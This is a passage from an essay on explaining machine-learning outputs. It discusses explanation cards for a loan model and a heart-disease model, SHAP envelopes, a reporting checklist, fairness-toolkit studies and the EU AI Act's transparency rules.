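Günther and colleagues designed explanation cards to solve this problem. The model's provider runs extra checks for one output and attaches the results in plain language. Software can fill in a text template, so nobody has to write each card by hand.

Their example of a loan card comes from a model trained on old German credit records, with amounts in Deutsche Marks. The counterfactual explanation on its own is that the applicant was refused for having no savings, and should open a savings account and put 100 DM in it. The card adds several things:

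- The advice holds for any amount above 100 DM, but only while the applicant doesn't open a checking account.
- Housing and other loans make no difference.
- Changes in other features, such as the applicant's job or number of dependants, may change the decision.
- The model refuses similar applicants for the same reason, and the same change would help them. "Similar" means people younger than 26.5 with no checking account and less than 100 DM in savings.

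The checking account condition shows why the card is useful. Hardly anyone would guess that opening a second kind of account could lose them the loan, and they couldn't learn this from the counterfactual alone.

The card is this precise because the model is a decision tree, so the software can take the conditions directly from the path of questions that leads to an acceptance. A random forest has no single such path, so its provider would need another way to find a region where the advice holds. That region might also be tiny, in which case the card would at least show that the advice is fragile, but it wouldn't give the applicant anything better to do.

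The warning about other features is much vaguer than the rest. An applicant who is about to change jobs learns only that this "may" matter. The card also describes the current model, so all the conditions could change if the bank retrains it before the applicant has saved the money.

### The envelope on the heart-disease card

The second example is for a doctor. It starts with the model's score for the patient and then defines the group of patients that the rest of the example covers: men aged 29 to 62, with resting blood pressure between 112 and 160, cholesterol between 157 and 325, and similar limits on the other features. A dependence plot for each feature follows, limited to patients in that group. In each plot, a line through the dots shows the feature's estimated effect, and two dotted lines form an envelope around it.

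To draw the envelope for age, the software calculates an ICE curve for each patient in the group. It then shifts each curve up or down until it passes through that patient's dot, and draws the highest and lowest values of all the curves.

In the earlier example with four kinds of heart patient, the young patient without angina has a SHAP value of −7 for age. Changing this patient from young to old raises the predicted risk from 10 to 30, so the shifted curve goes from −7 to +13.

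| Patient | Curve at "young" | Curve at "old" |
|---|---|---|
| Young, no angina | −7 | +13 |
| Old, no angina | −13 | +7 |
| Young, angina | −1 | −5 |
| Old, angina | +5 | +1 |
| **Envelope** | **−13 to +5** | **−5 to +13** |

The estimated effect rises from −4 to +4, but the envelope is 18 points wide at both ages. The doctor reads the envelope by starting from the patient's own dot. For the young patient with angina, at −1, the envelope at "old" runs from 4 points lower to 14 points higher, so the plot can't show whether this patient's predicted risk would rise or fall with age. For the young patient without angina, at −7, the envelope at "old" is 2 to 20 points higher, so the predicted risk can only rise. In an additive model, all the curves coincide and the envelope shrinks to a line, so the doctor can read the plot as an effect.

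This is an improvement over a general caveat, because doctors can use the same design to support a reading for one patient and rule it out for another. But doctors could misread the envelope too. Both of its edges rise by 8 points in the example, so someone who only glances at the plot might take the rise as confirmation that risk increases with age. The correct reading depends on the envelope's width and the position of the patient's dot.

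The envelope also covers only patients in the data, so a new patient who fits the group's description could have a curve that goes outside it. A provider can make the group smaller, which tends to narrow the envelope, but then the card applies to fewer people.

Günther and colleagues haven't tested whether the cards reduce misreading, and leave this to future studies. They acknowledge that the SHAP card is more technical than the loan card and hope that someone will develop a simpler one. For now, the case for explanation cards is that they contain the right information, but nobody knows how many doctors or loan applicants would use it correctly.

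### Cards for methods and cards for outputs

Explanation cards resemble an earlier proposal by Boggust and others for "saliency cards", which describe and compare saliency methods. These methods highlight the parts of an input, often an image, that mattered most to a prediction. Günther and colleagues say their explanation cards are for tables of data instead of images, and for readers who aren't experts.

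The two also help at different times. A card that describes a method is most useful when a practitioner is choosing one. It could include a warning that dependence plots mislead when features interact, but not the result of checking one patient's plot. A data scientist might want both, while a doctor who has no say in the choice of method needs only the result of that check.

### All the limits at once, or one at a time

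Günther and colleagues want providers to state in advance what readers can and can't conclude. One of their reasons is that a loan applicant, for example, can't inspect the bank's model, so it is unfair to make the applicant responsible for working out which assumptions hold. Xuan and colleagues' chatbot instead discloses a limit only when it is relevant to the reader's question.

Each approach addresses a weakness in the other. A SHAP chart has so many limits that a card covering all of them for a dozen features would be long, and participants in the 2024 experiment showed little interest in long texts. A chatbot can be brief because it answers one question at a time. But it can't help readers who never ask, and the people Xuan and colleagues interviewed rarely noticed that anything was missing.

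Only the chatbot has been tested on readers, and it worked well. The test didn't compare the chatbot with a list of conclusions to avoid or with the results of checks on the model, so the result isn't evidence against the cards.

I think the disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the two approaches supply different information. The chatbot relies on an entry written for each type of output. An entry about dependence plots would have to warn against reading them as effects, although that reading is correct for the bank's additive model. A card contains the result for the model at hand but isn't tailored to what the reader wants to know. A chatbot that could consult the card's calculations could answer the reader's question using the results for that model.

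### A reporting checklist

Checklists are aimed at the people who produce an output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes one with ten items for anyone who publishes SHAP values or similar results, and fills it in for a model that predicts whether borrowers will default:

| What to report | Answer in the credit example |
|---|---|
| 1. The model and the number being explained | Boosted trees; one person's probability of default |
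| 2. What counts as a feature, and how the display treats the values | 14 columns of the dataset |
| 3. The reference group | 1,000 records from the training data |
| 4. How the method handles unknown features | Interventional |
| 5. How it chooses combinations or orders of features | Exact calculation for trees |
| 6. Which mathematical conditions it satisfies | Seven, including that the values add up correctly |
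| 7. Approximation error and randomness | No sampling error |
| 8. Whether the values change when someone scrambles the model | They do |
| 9. Measures of faithfulness and stability | Error of 0.012 on a faithfulness test |
| 10. Known problems that apply here | Income and debt-to-income ratio are correlated (0.71) |

The third and fourth items would prevent a lot of confusion by themselves. Without them, a reader can't tell whether a borrower's SHAP value is measured against everyone or only against accepted applicants, or why two analysts got different values for correlated features.

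But the example also shows how easily a checklist can look complete when it isn't. The full wording of the ninth item calls for at least one measure of faithfulness and at least one of stability, but the example gives only a faithfulness measure. A doctor or loan officer who wants to generalise to similar people needs the stability measure. The answer to the tenth item leaves out causal misreading, which the same paper describes as a pervasive failure and which is an obvious danger in lending. Since the checklist's own short demonstration has these gaps, a busy analyst is likely to leave similar ones.

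None of the checklist's ten questions specifically covers whether features interact so strongly that a dependence plot misrepresents the effect of a change. An analyst could therefore answer all ten honestly and still publish a misleading plot. The checklist is meant to make results reproducible and state their assumptions, so this gap isn't really a criticism of it, but a completed checklist can't replace the kind of check on an explanation card. The paper proposes the list but doesn't test whether it changes what authors report or what readers conclude.

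### Good practice and box-ticking

Research on fairness gives some indication of what happens when organisations adopt such lists. Madaio and colleagues, who designed a fairness checklist with 48 practitioners in 2020, found that it could turn improvised habits into a regular process and support employees who wanted to raise concerns. An employee who has noticed a spike at 38 has a stronger case for delaying a launch if a required form includes a question about missing values. Madaio and colleagues also warned that people may misuse checklists that don't match practitioners' needs.

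In 2023, Balayn and colleagues studied 30 practitioners and found that fairness toolkits could improve or harm their practices. The study's title raises the possibility that the toolkits create a "checkbox culture". For example, the practitioners who tried to make a model fair by removing the sex column could easily have answered yes to "Have you removed sensitive features?", and that answer would have hidden the problem.

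The wording of a checklist item probably matters a lot for how well people read outputs. A tick next to "Have you reviewed the SHAP plots?" shows only that someone opened them. A question like "What would this plot look like if the missing values had been filled in badly?" can't be answered with a tick, and it gives the analyst something specific to look for. That fits the remark of the data scientist who found it hard to evaluate a tool's output without a hypothesis. The effect of wording is still a guess, because neither fairness study measured how accurately people read an output.

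### What the law requires

Providers in the European Union will soon have a legal reason to write this kind of guidance. Günther and colleagues explain that Article 13 of the AI Act, the transparency requirement for high-risk systems, requires the instructions for use to include, where applicable, the characteristics of the system relevant to explaining its output and the information deployers need to interpret that output.

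The obligation doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July, amended the AI Act. The rules will apply to stand-alone systems from December 2027, instead of the original August 2026, and to embedded systems from August 2028, as the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms. The National Law Review lists credit assessment in the first group and medical devices in the second. The bank's loan model would therefore come under the rules eight months before a heart-disease model built into a medical device.

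Article 13 covers the information a provider must give a deployer, such as a hospital that buys a model. Loan applicants have a separate right under Article 86 to get from the deployer a clear and meaningful explanation of a decision that seriously affects them. Günther and colleagues suggest that a provider's explanation card could help with both. A data scientist who is still building the model gets little from either article, because no deployer has the system yet.

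Much will depend on the technical standards that European standards bodies are now writing, because a provider that follows them will be presumed to comply. If a standard required only a section titled "Interpreting the output", most providers would include one, but it could be as uninformative as many of the limitations sections on Hugging Face. A standard could instead require evidence that typical deployers answer questions about the output correctly and recognize which questions it can't settle. The provisions that Günther and colleagues quote aim to enable deployers to interpret the output, but they don't mention testing whether deployers can.
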